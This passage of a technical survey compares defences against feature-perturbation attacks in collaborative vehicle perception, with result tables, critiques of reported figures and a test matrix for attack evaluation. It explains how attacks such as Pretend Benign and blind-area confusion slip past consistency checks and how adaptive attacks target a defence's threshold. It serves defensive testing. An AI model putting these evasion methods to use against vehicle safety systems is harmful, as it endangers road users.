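The main test uses 100 frames of one V2X-Sim scene with six vehicles and a fusion step that takes the mean. One of the ego vehicle's five collaborators runs a PGD attack that may change each feature value by up to 0.5, and ROBOSAC looks for three honest collaborators. These are the AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5, which also applies to the other AP scores below:

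| Run | AP |
|---|---|
| Five honest collaborators | 0.813 |
| Three honest collaborators | 0.780 |
| ROBOSAC, up to 7 draws | 0.773 |
| ROBOSAC, up to 3 draws | 0.748 |
| ROBOSAC, 1 draw | 0.698 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.635 |
| Attack without a defence | 0.397 |

Even with one draw per frame, the system performs better than the ego vehicle alone. If a draw fails, the ego vehicle only falls back on its own prediction, provided the check recognises the attacker.

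On a desktop graphics card, the ego vehicle's own prediction takes 17 milliseconds and each joint prediction takes 27 milliseconds. Its own prediction and seven draws together take 206 milliseconds, slightly more than the 200 milliseconds between frames in this dataset. A vehicle that receives ten frames a second has time for only three draws per frame. If the same vehicles stay together, the ego vehicle can keep a record of which ones it has cleared, and the average speed rises from 14 to 37 frames a second.

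Later papers criticise ROBOSAC for needing to know the share of attackers, but Li and colleagues also describe a way to estimate it. The ego vehicle starts by trusting everyone and tries smaller subsets until one agrees. It then retries the larger sizes, in case the earlier failures were bad luck. The average estimates were within 0.02 of the true share. The process took about 8 draws in total with one attacker among five collaborators and 59 with four attackers, so it is slow when the ego vehicle most needs the estimate.

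The check doesn't depend on how the attacker computed its perturbation, so it generalizes to other attacks better than adversarial training does. A model trained against PGD had an AP of 0.756 under PGD but 0.432 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. ROBOSAC had an AP of 0.779 under PGD and 0.745 under Carlini-Wagner.

### Testing each participant against honest traffic

A designer who uses ROBOSAC has to pick the threshold by hand. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) instead derives it from recordings of honest traffic. It also tests each participant separately, so the receiver doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. The method requires clean recordings and still assumes that the ego vehicle is honest.

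MADE computes two statistics for each participant. The first, the match loss, compares the ego vehicle's own boxes with those it gets after adding that one participant. An algorithm pairs up the boxes, and each pair contributes

$$\max(p - p',\ 0) + (1 - \text{IoU})$$

where $p$ is the confidence before adding the participant and $p'$ the confidence after. If a car's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and its box moves so far that the IoU is 0.5, the pair contributes 1.1. If the confidence rises to 0.95 and the IoU is 0.9, it contributes 0.1.

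The loss is averaged over the boxes that the ego vehicle had before fusion. A car that appears only after fusion has no match in its class and adds nothing to the loss, so an honest participant can report hidden objects without looking suspicious. An attacker that only invents objects would also raise the loss very little.

The second statistic, the collaborative reconstruction loss, is computed from features. MADE subtracts the ego vehicle's own fused map from the map it gets after adding the participant, and passes the difference through an autoencoder trained on such differences between honest vehicles. If the autoencoder reproduces the difference badly, MADE treats the participant as suspicious.

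To turn a loss into a decision, MADE ranks it among the losses of honest participants in $n$ calibration cases. The result is a conformal p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration losses at least as large}}{1 + n}$$

If two of 99 calibration losses are at least as large as the participant's, the p-value is 3/100 = 0.03. In the same kind of traffic, an honest participant's loss is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration losses, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. This holds for any distribution of losses, but not if the traffic differs from the calibration recordings.

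Because MADE tests two statistics, an honest participant has two chances to be dropped by mistake. MADE therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it drops a participant if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025 or if both are at most 0.05. For example, it keeps a participant with p-values of 0.03 and 0.20 but drops one with 0.03 and 0.04.

### What MADE gains and loses

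In a test on V2X-Sim, one of four vehicles was an attacker that could change each value by at most 0.2. Its PGD attack lowered average precision (AP) from 0.618 to 0.224. MADE restored AP to 0.584 and ROBOSAC to 0.540, while perfect detection of attackers would give 0.598. MADE caught 95 percent of attackers at the 0.2 limit and 59 percent at a limit of 0.05, but the weaker attack lowered the undefended system's AP only to 0.533.

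The defense wrongly flagged 5.5 to 7.6 percent of honest participants, slightly above the target. The calibration scenes contained two or three vehicles and the test scenes contained four, which may explain the excess. The rate is per participant, so if four honest participants each face a 5 percent risk and the errors are independent, the receiver drops at least one of them in about 19 percent of frames.

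On DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings with one vehicle and one roadside unit, permanently ignoring the roadside unit would have worked at least as well as MADE under every attack tested. The roadside unit is the only other participant and always the attacker, so a perfect detector drops it in every frame. The perfect detector's AP of 0.594 is therefore the ego-only baseline. Under the strongest attack, MADE raised AP from 0.280 to 0.593.

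Without an attack, MADE lowers the AP of collaboration from 0.650 to 0.606, losing about four fifths of what the roadside unit contributes. The reconstruction loss must be causing MADE to drop honest data in far more than 5 percent of frames. With the match loss alone, AP was 0.649 without an attack and 0.590 under the strongest attack. Combining the two losses gives a higher average AP only if more than about 93 percent of frames are under attack.

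Zhao and colleagues also tested several attackers on V2X-Sim. With MADE, AP was 0.485 when all three collaborators attacked independently, just below the ego-only score of 0.496, and fell to 0.440 when they planned their perturbations together. Testing participants separately can miss a coordinated group, because each perturbation may do little harm without the others.

MADE needs one joint prediction per participant. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, running the ego vehicle's own prediction and three checks one after another would take 98 milliseconds, plus the time for the autoencoder. The checks don't depend on one another, so a computer with enough capacity could run them at the same time.

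### Halving the group

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *CP-Guard*, try to reduce the number of these predictions by testing participants in groups. The ego vehicle splits the other participants into two halves and makes a joint prediction with each. If a joint prediction agrees with the one it makes alone, it accepts everyone in that half. If not, it splits that half again, and continues until it has isolated the attackers or found enough collaborators. It doesn't need to know the number of attackers in advance.

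For one attacker among 64 participants, halving takes 12 checks instead of 64. It helps much less in small groups. With five collaborators, Hu and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 checks for one attacker, 6.6 for two, 7.6 for three and 8 for four, whereas testing each collaborator individually always takes five. Halving's advantage over ROBOSAC is in the worst case, where it took 8 checks and ROBOSAC took 46.

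Group tests can also hide an attacker. If the fusion step takes the mean, a participant tested alone with the ego vehicle has half of the weight, while one tested in a group of three has a quarter. An attacker that would fail the test alone may therefore pass in a group, and the ego vehicle then accepts the whole group. However, attackers that depend on one another's perturbations are easier to detect when they are tested in the same group.

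The experiments use a different task, in which the system labels each cell of a ground map with a class such as road, vehicle or building. The score is the mean IoU over these classes, which can't be compared with AP. Without an attack, it was 0.405 with collaboration and 0.371 for the ego vehicle alone. PGD lowered the collaborative score to 0.143, and CP-Guard restored it to 0.393. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, CP-Guard raised it from 0.298 to 0.380, only 0.009 above the score for the ego vehicle alone. The paper doesn't state how many vehicles attacked in these runs.

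The "consistency loss" in CP-Guard is really a similarity, so honest groups score higher. One line of the published pseudocode contradicts the rule in the text by accepting a single participant when its score is below the threshold. A reimplementation that copies this line would apply the threshold in the wrong direction.

*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to object detection and replaces the fixed threshold with one that changes during driving. It uses two sliding windows of recent values to keep false alarms low as the surroundings change. Honest participants disagree by different amounts at a busy junction and on an empty road, so no fixed threshold suits both. But an attacker's data can also shift a threshold that follows recent data, so a tester should check whether a slowly growing attack loosens it.

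### Checking features before making a prediction

All the checks so far need extra predictions. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by examining the features directly. The ego vehicle aligns a participant's feature map with its own and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network uses the difference to classify the participant as honest or malicious, and the ego vehicle makes a single joint prediction with the participants that passed. Subtracting removes much of the scene content that both vehicles see, which would otherwise make the classification harder.

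The classifier learns from labelled examples, both honest and attacked. Hu and colleagues built a dataset of 42,200 examples from 9,000 V2X-Sim frames, using PGD, BIM, Carlini-Wagner, a single gradient step and random noise. Part of the training objective pulls honest examples into a tight cluster and pushes attacked ones away from it, in the hope that new attacks will also fall outside. CP-Guard+ avoids the repeated predictions but again depends on known attacks, which the CP-uniGuard paper criticises.

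On test data with the same five attacks, the classifier caught nearly all PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner perturbations and wrongly flagged at most 0.2 percent of honest participants. When perturbations were limited to 0.1, it caught only 57 percent of the single-step attacks and 56 percent of the noise. The low false-alarm rate may not hold in new places, particularly if neighbouring frames from one scene were in both the training and the test data.

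Hu and colleagues also compared three defences on the same detection task. The table gives AP for attacks that may change each value by up to 0.5:

| Attack | Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | MADE | CP-Guard+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 0.114 | 0.637 | 0.648 | 0.695 |
| BIM | 1 | 0.101 | 0.638 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 0.047 | 0.625 | 0.647 | 0.606 |
| PGD | 2 | 0.017 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
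| BIM | 2 | 0.014 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.663 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 0.007 | 0.598 | 0.629 | 0.585 |

CP-Guard+ did best of the three defences against PGD and BIM, but worst against Carlini-Wagner. At a limit of 0.25, however, it did best against all three attacks, with an AP of 0.694 to 0.734 for one attacker, compared with 0.799 without an attack.

The drop in AP from 0.694 to 0.606 between the two limits is hard to reconcile with the detection rates. If CP-Guard+ had caught every Carlini-Wagner attacker at both limits, as it did on the test data, the ego vehicle would have fused the same honest features each time and AP would have barely changed. The classifier probably either missed some attackers or rejected more of the honest participants.

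The comparison may also be unfair to the older defences. ROBOSAC and MADE score about 20 points lower at the stricter IoU threshold of 0.7 than at the looser one, while CP-Guard+ and the undefended system drop only one or two points in most runs. Dropping participants shouldn't make the remaining boxes so much less precise. In the original test of ROBOSAC, the stricter threshold lowered its score by under three points, and that of the ego vehicle alone by only 3.4. The older defences may have run with a different detector or different settings in this comparison.

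### When the ego vehicle's own data may be false

An attacker can shine laser pulses into the ego vehicle's LiDAR or intercept its sensor data, so the ego vehicle's features can be false even if its computer has not been compromised. *All Vehicles Can Lie* presents a defence called PRBI, which compares each new result with the last accepted one rather than with the ego vehicle's own result. In V2X-Sim, the Jaccard similarity between consecutive clean frames was around 0.8, but it rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

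If the similarity falls below 0.35, PRBI splits all the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups. It makes a prediction with each group and compares each prediction with the previous frame. If a group's prediction agrees with that frame, every vehicle in the group gets one pass.

PRBI also uses the passes to estimate the number of attackers. In a random split, each attacker has an even chance of landing in the other group, so a group is free of all $k$ attackers with probability $2^{-k}$. If a share $\eta$ of the individual results are passes, the estimate is $\log_2(1/\eta)$. For example, five vehicles produce 20 individual results in four frames. If four are passes, the estimate is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, which PRBI rounds down to 2.

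In practice, PRBI splits the vehicles by suspicion rather than at random. It puts the most suspicious vehicles, as many as the estimated number of attackers, into one group and the rest into a second. If the estimate is too low, an attacker remains in the second group, that group fails the check and the estimate rises. If the estimate is high enough and the suspicion ranking is right, the second group passes and the estimate falls. As long as the check never passes a group with an attacker in it, the attackers are eventually the only vehicles that have never passed.

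The number of joint predictions per frame is low. This comparison gives averages for five participants, with the first column added for reference:

| Attackers | Testing each one | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | PRBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.89 | 4.79 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 10.36 | 6.60 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.29 | 7.59 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.73 | 8.00 | 2.86 |

The ROBOSAC figures are for its hardest setting, where it searches for all the honest participants at once. When it searched for only three of four, it averaged 2.3 draws. PRBI's five include the ego vehicle, which the other methods don't test.

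PRBI reduces the number of checks per frame by spreading them over time. With five vehicles, it identified the attackers after two to four frames on average. When the number of attackers grew in proportion to the number of vehicles, it took about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At the dataset's five frames a second, that is about 20 seconds and up to 100 seconds, so oncoming vehicles would have passed long before PRBI finished checking them.

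With two attackers among five vehicles and V2VNet as the fusion model, PRBI raised AP from below 0.2 to 0.689 under PGD, 0.688 under BIM and 0.719 under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 0.564 for an honest ego vehicle alone. PRBI recovered 79.4 to 86.9 percent of the lost AP, which the abstract misdescribes as restoring precision to that percentage of its level before the attack. Averaged over the attacks, AP in the same setting was 0.641 with ROBOSAC, 0.684 with CP-Guard's search and 0.699 with PRBI. PRBI found every attacker in these tests, but with two attackers it also misjudged 6 percent of honest vehicles, because it sometimes stopped before clearing them.

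PRBI relies on the first frame being clean instead of on the ego vehicle being trustworthy. If an attack is already under way when the system starts, the reference is false and honest vehicles' results will not match it. Li and colleagues had tried using the previous frame as a reference for ROBOSAC, mainly to save time. This raised ROBOSAC's speed from 14 to 19 frames a second, but lowered the share of frames in which it found a clean subset within its budget from 98 to 85 percent.

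### Choosing the threshold

CP-Guard's results show most clearly what happens when a threshold is too loose or too strict. Hu and colleagues varied the similarity that a group needed to pass, with a PGD attack running throughout. These are the mean IoU scores:

| Required similarity | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.260 |
| 0.05 | 0.378 |
| 0.08 | 0.393 |
| 0.10 | 0.392 |
| 0.12 | 0.380 |
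| 0.15 | 0.375 |

At a setting of 0.02, the ego vehicle admits attackers and scores much lower than the 0.371 it would score alone. At 0.15, it rejects most honest participants along with the attackers and scores barely above 0.371. The best setting keeps about two thirds of the benefit of collaboration.

Under attack, a threshold that is too loose reduces performance far more than one that is too strict. But most frames on a real road would presumably be free of attacks, and a strict threshold reduces performance somewhat in all of them. Suppose the strictest setting also scores 0.375 without an attack, and the loosest scores 0.405. The loosest setting then has the higher average unless attackers affect more than about 20 percent of frames. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious.

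The best threshold also depends on the attack. ROBOSAC's AP stayed between 0.761 and 0.780 when Li and colleagues varied its threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, probably because the attack was so strong that attacked and honest results hardly overlapped. A weaker attack narrows the gap between attacked and honest results, as MADE's lower detection rate at the smallest limit shows.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* defends a loose threshold because an attack that barely changes the result does little harm. That argument is reasonable if the attacker wants to lower AP as far as possible, but it fails if the small change is a missing pedestrian, since nearly all the other boxes would still agree.

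A receiver can reduce false alarms by comparing only what the ego vehicle itself sees, roughly as MADE's match loss does. But an attacker who knows this rule can confine its changes to areas the ego vehicle can't see.

Testers can measure how much a threshold harms normal collaboration before they run any attack. They replay clean recordings, count the objects that only one participant can see, and record how often the defence drops that participant. If the defence is more likely to drop participants that report more of these objects, it removes collaboration where it would help the ego vehicle most.

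## Testing each defence against more than one class of attack

Liu and colleagues ran the same defences against two attacks on NUS-WIDE, the dataset of images with text, and the order of the defences changed from one attack to the other. In both tests the last of the four participants, which holds half of the text data, was dishonest. In one test it used a white-box gradient search (PGD) to make the fusion centre answer "grass". In the other it flipped its features with an amplification of 10. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* gives these robust accuracies in percent:

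| Defence | White-box PGD, target "grass" | Feature flipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 ± 0.3 | 68.4 ± 17.5 |
| Manifold projection | 81.3 ± 1.2 | 64.3 ± 11.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8 ± 6.3 | 68.8 ± 16.9 |
| Randomised ablation | 65.3 ± 5.3 | 77.2 ± 2.1 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 2.5 |
| Purification | 83.7 ± 0.9 | 82.1 ± 0.7 |

Which defence ranks second depends on which attack a developer tests. Manifold projection is second against PGD and last against flipping, though the spreads in the flipping results are too wide to distinguish its 64.3 from the undefended system's 68.4. Adversarial training hardly helps against PGD but is second against flipping.

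### Why the order changes

PGD moves the features in whatever directions change the classifier's answer fastest. Nothing makes those directions resemble real data, so an autoencoder trained on clean features can remove much of the change. Flipping survives projection because it follows the patterns of clean data in reverse. Multiplying the flipping perturbation $e$ by the true features $m$, number by number, and adding up the results measures this overlap, with $A$ as the amplification:

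$$\langle e, m \rangle = -(1+A)\sum_{i\ \text{dishonest}} \|m_i\|_2^2$$

If the attacker's true features are (2, −1) and the amplification is 10, the perturbation is (−22, 11) and the sum is 2 × (−22) + (−1) × 11 = −55. For a perturbation unrelated to the data, the sum would be close to zero on average. Liu and colleagues also measured the error between each method's reconstruction and the reconstruction of the true features. Under flipping, purification had a much smaller error than projection on almost all of the first 1,000 test cases.

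Randomised smoothing raises the score under PGD from 4.5 to 41.8 percent, probably because the added noise disrupts a perturbation that depends on precise values. When the attacker instead enlarges its features tenfold, the noise is too small by comparison to have much effect, and smoothing gains only 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues also tried an idealised version in which the attacker's identity is known and noise is added only to its features. This version scored 48.7 and 70.8 percent under the two attacks, so identifying the attacker helps little if the receiver keeps using its data.

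In randomised ablation, PGD pushes the three pairs that include the attacker towards voting "grass". Flipping probably scatters their votes over several labels, which makes it easier for the three honest pairs to win.

### What the comparison mixes together

The attackers in the two columns differ in what they know as well as in whether they are targeted. The targeted attacker has the whole model and the honest features, while the untargeted one has neither. The table has no white-box attacker that tries to cause any error. Such an attacker could always choose to flip its features, so projection would score at most about 64 percent against it, despite the 81.3 in the PGD column.

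The attacks also differ in how much they change the features. Liu and colleagues set no limit on PGD's changes, but ran it for 50 steps of 0.1. If each step uses only the sign of the gradient, as in standard PGD, no feature value can change by more than 5. Flipping with an amplification of 10 turns a value of 1 into −10, a change of 11. PGD, the white-box attack, may therefore have made smaller changes than flipping.

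The PGD test used 1,000 cases and the flipping test 10,000. Sampling error is about 1.2 points for a score of 81.3 percent on 1,000 cases, which is too small to explain projection's 17-point drop. The choice of target matters more for interpreting the lowest scores, because a successful push towards "grass" leaves pictures of grass correctly classified. The undefended 4.5 percent may therefore be the share of grass pictures in the test set. In that case, the attack succeeded almost every time, and 4.5 percent is the lowest score it could produce.

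The two scores for adversarial training belong to different models. For the PGD test, Liu and colleagues trained on PGD attacks with the same target label. For the flipping test, they trained a new model on untargeted PGD. Neither model was tested against the other attack, so the scores don't show how a product, which runs one set of weights, would handle both.

The flipping result for adversarial training also needs checking, because a variant that attacks one random participant at a time during training has the same score, 80.8 ± 2.5. The two methods match again, at 69.2 ± 5.6, when another participant is silent. A copying error seems more likely than two training methods agreeing to the decimal in both average and spread.

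The phone-and-watch data allow a fairer comparison. Both attackers have the same aim there, because there are only two labels, and the same participant, the time of day, attacks in both tests:

| Defence | White-box PGD | Feature flipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 ± 16.9 | 69.6 ± 8.8 |
| Manifold projection | 53.6 ± 35.7 | 75.0 ± 4.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | 42.4 ± 17.9 | 70.4 ± 8.0 |
| Adversarial training | 19.8 ± 34.1 | 78.9 ± 6.8 |
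| Adversarial training, one participant at a time | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 71.1 ± 5.7 |
| Purification | 79.0 ± 5.0 | 82.6 ± 2.7 |

Every defence does worse against PGD here, and the attacker's aim can't explain why. The attacker's knowledge probably explains most of the gap, and the remaining difference between the attacks is the size of their changes. Projection did well against PGD on NUS-WIDE but not here, so an autoencoder doesn't reliably remove gradient perturbations.

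The score of 0.0 is below the undefended system's 40.4 percent. Training may have weakened the model, or the attack's search may have stopped too early on the undefended one. Liu and colleagues chose the PGD settings to beat the undefended model, yet two in five of its predictions withstood the attack. Running the attack with more steps and several random starts would show which explanation is right.

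### Whether the attack passed through the defence

A white-box attacker should know the defence as well as the classifier. Liu and colleagues describe their gradient as the slope of the classifier's loss with respect to the attacker's features, and they mention no step through the autoencoder or the search that purifies the features. A tester can check this in their published code. If the gradient skipped the defence, the scores of 81.3 and 83.7 percent on NUS-WIDE apply to an attacker that knows the classifier but not the projection or purification in front of it.

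Projection has been tested against feature flipping, an attack designed to exploit its weakness, but purification has had no equivalent test. Liu and colleagues caution that stopping existing attacks doesn't prove that a defence is secure in general, because new defences attract attacks adapted to them. They rely on their theorems to prove security, but they haven't shown that the theorems' condition holds on either dataset.

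An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. It is easy to build against projection, because the autoencoder is an ordinary network and the gradient can pass through it. It is harder to build against purification, because the output comes from up to 110 search steps. A tester can differentiate through all the steps, which takes a lot of memory, or use an approximate gradient that treats purification as if it left the features unchanged.

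The theorems suggest a more direct test. Let $m^*$ be the true list of features. The tester looks for another list $z$ that the autoencoder reproduces, that the classifier labels wrongly, and that satisfies

$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|z_i - m^*_i\|_2 \;<\; \sum_{i\ \text{dishonest}} \|z_i - m^*_i\|_2$$

Suppose the honest blocks of $z$ differ from the truth by 0.5 in total and the attacker's block differs by 2. If the attacker sends its block of $z$, the total distance from the received features is 0.5 for $z$ and 2 for the true list. Purification minimises this distance, so it returns $z$ and the wrong label. Running the search for longer can't fix this, because $z$ has the smaller distance. If the tester finds no such list, an attack might still succeed by making the real algorithm stop at a poor solution, so the gradient test is also necessary.

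### False objects give crude attacks away

For vehicles, an attack that does enormous damage to an undefended system may be easy to stop. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, argue that earlier attacks disturb the shared features indiscriminately and so create many false objects, which consistency checks readily detect. *GLST* provides the numbers. Its tests use OPV2V and Where2comm, a fusion method in which vehicles send only the parts of their maps that matter most for detection. These are the results for one attacker and no defence, with AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

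| Attack | AP | False objects per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Pretend Benign | 0.37 | 2.65 |
| PGD | 0.04 | 29.81 |
| BIM | about 0 | 321.22 |

Suppose the ego vehicle detects ten cars by itself. PGD adds about 29 false objects, so even if all ten cars are still detected, the Jaccard similarity between the vehicle's own result and the collaborative one is 10/39, or 0.26. Pretend Benign adds only about two objects, which gives 10/12, or 0.83. A check that compares whole results can easily separate the PGD attack from honest data, but not Pretend Benign.

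Pretend Benign exploits the ego vehicle's ability to check other participants' reports only against its own observations. The attack largely preserves the detections the vehicle is sure of and concentrates its changes where the vehicle is uncertain or sees nothing, which is also where honest participants change the result.

The supplement to *Pretend Benign* tests this on the real two-car recordings of V2V4Real. FLD is a second defence, which the researchers improved for these tests. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

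| Attack | No defence | ROBOSAC | FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Tu and colleagues' attack | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pretend Benign | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

At this threshold, Pretend Benign does the least damage of the four attacks when there is no defence, but by far the most when either defence is used. It got past ROBOSAC 98 percent of the time and FLD 83 percent of the time, while the other three attacks never got past either defence. With only two cars, rejecting the attacker leaves the ego vehicle alone, so 0.49 is presumably the ego-only baseline. Honest collaboration raises the score by 0.06 from that baseline, and an attacker that ROBOSAC fails to reject lowers it by 0.34.

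The supplement also tests attacks computed on a substitute model, and AP was sometimes lower with ROBOSAC than without it. On a victim with the PointPillars backbone and attention fusion, two such attacks left an AP of 0.69 and 0.72 at a threshold of 0.7. With ROBOSAC, AP was 0.61 in both cases. The identical scores suggest that ROBOSAC had rejected its collaborators and fallen back on the ego vehicle's own data, although the researchers count the results as evidence that the attack gets past the defence. AP alone can't show whether a defence accepted an attacker or rejected an honest participant, so a tester should record which participants the defence dropped.

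The supplement proposes that trusted participants help the ego vehicle check the regions it can't judge. This works only if a trusted participant can see those regions.

### From one attacker to several

The number of attackers can reverse a ranking just as the type of attack can. *From Threat to Trust* (2025) presents LUCIA, a defence for fusion methods that use attention, alongside the SOMBRA attack. According to *GLST*, LUCIA measures how far each participant's features are from everyone else's and gives outliers less weight. The GLST defence uses three comparisons instead of one. It compares a participant's features as a whole with the others' features, its features in critical areas with a group average, and the pattern in those areas with the ego vehicle's pattern. The critical areas are places where the ego vehicle's features are strong but its detections uncertain. These are the AP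 scores at a threshold of 0.5:

| Attack | Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend Benign | 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Pretend Benign | 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Pretend Benign | 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Pretend Benign | 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| PGD | 1 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| PGD | 2 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
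| PGD | 3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| PGD | 4 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

LUCIA is the best defence against a single attacker, but it is nearly useless against two. Attackers that use the same method produce similar features, so each makes the other look less like an outlier. With two Pretend Benign attackers, LUCIA assigned an average trust of 0.68 to honest participants and 0.62 to attackers, while GLST assigned 0.32 and 0.02. The two trust scales may differ, but GLST separates the groups far more clearly.

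ROBOSAC's result for Pretend Benign rises from 0.49 with one attacker to 0.75 with two. A second attacker can't really help the defence, because an attacker who controls two vehicles could attack with only one. Perhaps one attacker changed the boxes too little to fail the check and two changed them enough. The tests with more attackers may also have used different scenes, since they need more vehicles. Whatever the reason, ROBOSAC's score against *up to* two attackers should be given as 0.49.

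GLST's formulas have a weakness that these tests don't reveal. All three comparisons divide a participant's deviation by the largest deviation in the group, so a participant that deviates most on all three gets the same trust score whether its deviations are large or small. In frames with only two vehicles, which OPV2V includes, the vehicle other than the ego vehicle always deviates most, so it gets the same score whether it is honest or attacking.

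In a larger honest group, the vehicle with the most unusual view loses weight in every frame. The results tables don't include a run of GLST without an attacker, so they don't show how much this reduces performance. They also leave out the ego-only baseline. None of the attackers tried to keep GLST's three measures low.

### From one frame to several

*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents both an attack on defences that check each frame separately and a defence that uses earlier frames. The attack, called blind area confusion, estimates where the ego vehicle sees poorly and puts most of its errors there, while limiting how much the detections change. Like Pretend Benign, it exploits the difficulty of telling a false object from a real one hidden from the ego vehicle's view.

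The GCP defence combines two checks. The first, like MADE, compares detections with and without a participant, but it gives less weight to disagreements where the ego vehicle's perception is uncertain. The second traces the boxes of uncertain objects back through several frames and uses an autoencoder trained on normal motion to reconstruct each path. A poor reconstruction counts as evidence against the participant, and so does a box with no earlier match. An object that an honest participant has only just seen also has no earlier match, so a tester should measure false alarms at junctions, where vehicles keep coming into view.

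Tao and colleagues tested GCP on V2X-Sim with two attackers that sent false data only some of the time. The table gives GCP's lead in AP at a threshold of 0.5, in percent:

| Rival defence | GCP's lead under blind area confusion |
|---|---|
| MADE | 12.64 |
| CP-Guard | 9.42 |
| ROBOSAC | 8.53 |
| Voting on finished boxes | 6.26 |

The closest rival is the simplest defence, which collects the boxes that each vehicle detects by itself and keeps those that enough vehicles agree on. It did better under this attack than the three specialised defences, so a comparison of complex defences should include a simple one too.

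In the results text, GCP leads by only 0.47 to 0.79 percent against PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner. The abstract claims a lead of 5 to 8 percent for the same kind of attack, and up to 34.69 percent under blind area confusion. The smaller figures are safer to quote, and they show that checking earlier frames adds little against attacks that a single frame already exposes.

### A check that reveals its own gaps

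A defence can also help the attacker through the information it makes participants share. In CAD, a defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, vehicles exchange maps that mark each place as free, occupied or unknown. If an attacker invents a car where an honest vehicle's map shows free space, the contradiction exposes the fake car. But the maps also show every participant, including the attacker, which places no honest vehicle can see.

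*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* exploits this with an attack that represents the vehicles and the overlap between their views as a graph. A neural network uses recent graphs to predict where and when a false change is least likely to be contradicted. If the vehicles don't exchange such maps, the attack estimates them from the shared features.

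The next table gives the defence success rate in percent, where a low number means the attack usually worked. The ray-casting attacks compute what a scanner would record if an object were added or removed. The second column shows how many points of AP an undefended system loses under each attack.

| Attack | AP lost, no defence | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, untargeted | 62.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
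| Blind area confusion | 16.7 | 23.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 90.5 |
| Ray casting, invented object | 1.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 |
| Ray casting, hidden object | 3.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 90.1 |
| View graph, invented object | 1.8 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| View graph, hidden object | 4.2 | 12.2 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 78.2 |

The most destructive attack is the only one that every defence stops completely, and the attack that reduces AP the least works best against CAD. Against the other three defences, ray casting already succeeded about as often as the new attack does, so the view graph adds almost nothing. Against CAD, the view graph lowers the defence's success rate on invented objects from 83.5 to 32.0 percent, a drop of 51.5 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 62 percent reduction, relative to the earlier rate.

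CAD still does at least as well as the other defences in every row. In these tests, exchanging the maps helps the honest vehicles more than the attacker, so the results give no reason to stop exchanging them.

CAD's success rate can also fall below 32.0 percent. That figure applies when the attacker can place the false object within an area 20 m across, and with an area of 50 m the rate fell to 14.8 percent. The attack also stops when its predicted chance of success is low. Without that rule, CAD stopped 85.3 percent of false objects, about as many as with ray casting. Because the rule makes attacks less frequent, testers should report how often the attacker went ahead as well as how often it succeeded.

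In the same study, GCP's success against blind area confusion rose from 28.0 percent for a single-frame attack to 86.0 percent when the attack continued for three more frames. Much of this improvement may have nothing to do with GCP's checks on motion over time, because a longer attack gives any defence more chances to succeed. ROBOSAC, which judges each frame by itself, also improved, from 23.0 to 74.2 percent. Four independent chances at the single-frame rates would give 73 percent for GCP and 65 percent for ROBOSAC.

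The view-graph attack adapts to the information that vehicles exchange, but it doesn't optimise against the decision rule of a particular defence. A fully adaptive attack on CAD would also optimise against CAD's decision rule, and might succeed more often.

### A test matrix

A tester can organise the attacks by knowledge and aim. Each cell in this table needs one run with a single attacker and another with the largest number of attackers that the security claim covers:

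| The attacker knows | Any error | One chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own features | Silence, flipping at several amplifications, enlarging without flipping, random noise | Replaying its own features from a different situation |
| A substitute model | Transferred perturbations that damage the whole output | Transferred perturbations aimed at one label or object |
| The whole model, but not the defence | PGD and Carlini-Wagner with several starts | The same searches, aimed at one label or object |
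| The model and the defence (adaptive) | A search that includes the defence | The same search, aimed at one label or object |

The matrix has 16 cells because it combines four levels of attacker knowledge, two aims and two attacker counts. When several attackers know the model, they should plan their perturbations together.

For a defence that drops participants, the adaptive row needs a different objective from plain PGD. If $s(\delta)$ is the suspicion score that the defence computes and $\tau$ the threshold above which it drops a participant, the attacker solves

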